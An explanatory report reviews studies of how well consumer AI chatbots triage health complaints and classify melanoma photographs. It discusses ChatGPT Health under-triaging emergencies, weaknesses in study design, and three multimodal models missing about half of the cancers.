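OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 written cases, each under 16 test conditions, for a total of 960 responses. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but for diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) and impending respiratory failure, it recommended being seen within 24 to 48 hours.

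The 960 responses are less evidence than they seem because they came from only 30 scenarios. According to the methods section of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, each scenario was written twice, with and without test results and examination findings, to make 60 cases. If the scenarios were spread evenly over the four levels of urgency, only seven or eight were emergencies, and repeated errors on a few of them could account for the 52%.

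*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* concludes nearly the opposite about earlier versions. It finds that they may be effective at identifying emergencies, but that most are unreliable for anything less urgent. The spectrum effect could explain some of the disagreement, because a chatbot will do well on a set of textbook strokes and worse on a set with many emergencies that are still developing. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers pose the cases also affects the results. All three papers tested the software on written cases, without a patient asking the questions.

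Other studies involve the public but measure something else. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* reports that chatbots answered everyday health questions from general users with nearly 76% accuracy, but that does not show what people did with the answers. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free website that checks symptoms through a questionnaire or a chatbot. The study recorded how urgent the recommended care was and what users intended to do, but without a diagnosis for each person, it cannot show whether the advice was right. It also counted only completed sessions, so it missed anyone who gave up partway through.

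A Chinese trial comes closer to the Oxford design. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's registration, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration*, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. Each person read one of 48 short cases and guessed the cause and the urgency. They then revised their answers using either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, according to Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. Comparing the two sets of answers would show whether the chatbot led people to correct wrong answers or abandon right ones. No results seem to be public yet.

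These studies do not show whether the gap has narrowed. Newer models may well be better at asking for missing details, but a test that gives the model a complete written case cannot measure that.

### Chatbots and photographs of melanoma

People can also send a chatbot a photograph of a mole. In March 2026, Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues tested three multimodal models, which accept images as well as text (*From ABCD to AI*, 2026). They used 100 close-up photographs from the public 2024 archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Histology had confirmed half the lesions as malignant and half as benign. Each model had to label every photograph and state its confidence.

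| Model | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity | Harmless lesions cleared | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 of 50 | 48% | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 | 24 of 50 | 48% | 47 of 50 | 94% |
| Grok 4 | 26 of 50 | 52% | 41 of 50 | 82% |

With 50 cancers, the 95% confidence interval around 48% runs from about 34% to 63%. All three models did better than random flagging, since their sensitivity and specificity each add up to at least 130%, but they missed about half of the cancers. The test would have favoured the models, because the researchers had picked photographs with good focus and lighting, and some of these public images may have been in the training data.

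The low sensitivity is partly due to the models' threshold for a warning. Andrei and colleagues calculated from the confidence scores that the models would rank a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion 75% to 80% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore catch more cancers but also cause more false alarms.

Consulting a second chatbot would have offered little protection, because all three models missed the same 20 cancers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed only about six or seven of the same cancers. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions* suggests that users ask the same question several times and compare models. That may help with written symptoms, but it would have caught few of these cancers. Users could not have spotted the errors from the stated confidence either. Gemini 3's stated confidence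 averaged 85% when it called a cancer benign and 86% when it was right.

These results come from image classification under artificial conditions. The researchers accessed the models through a third-party website, and several newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, declined to classify the photographs. The test therefore cannot show whether newer models detect melanoma better. For someone at home, a refusal that leads them to see a doctor would be safer than a confident "benign", and even a chatbot that classifies a mole as benign might still recommend an appointment.

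The models also had no information about the patient or how the lesion had changed. In Eindhoven, patients' answers to a questionnaire had halved SkinVision's false alarms, so a chatbot that asked the right questions might do better than one given only a photograph. But it would then depend on people knowing what to mention, which many participants in the Oxford trial did not.
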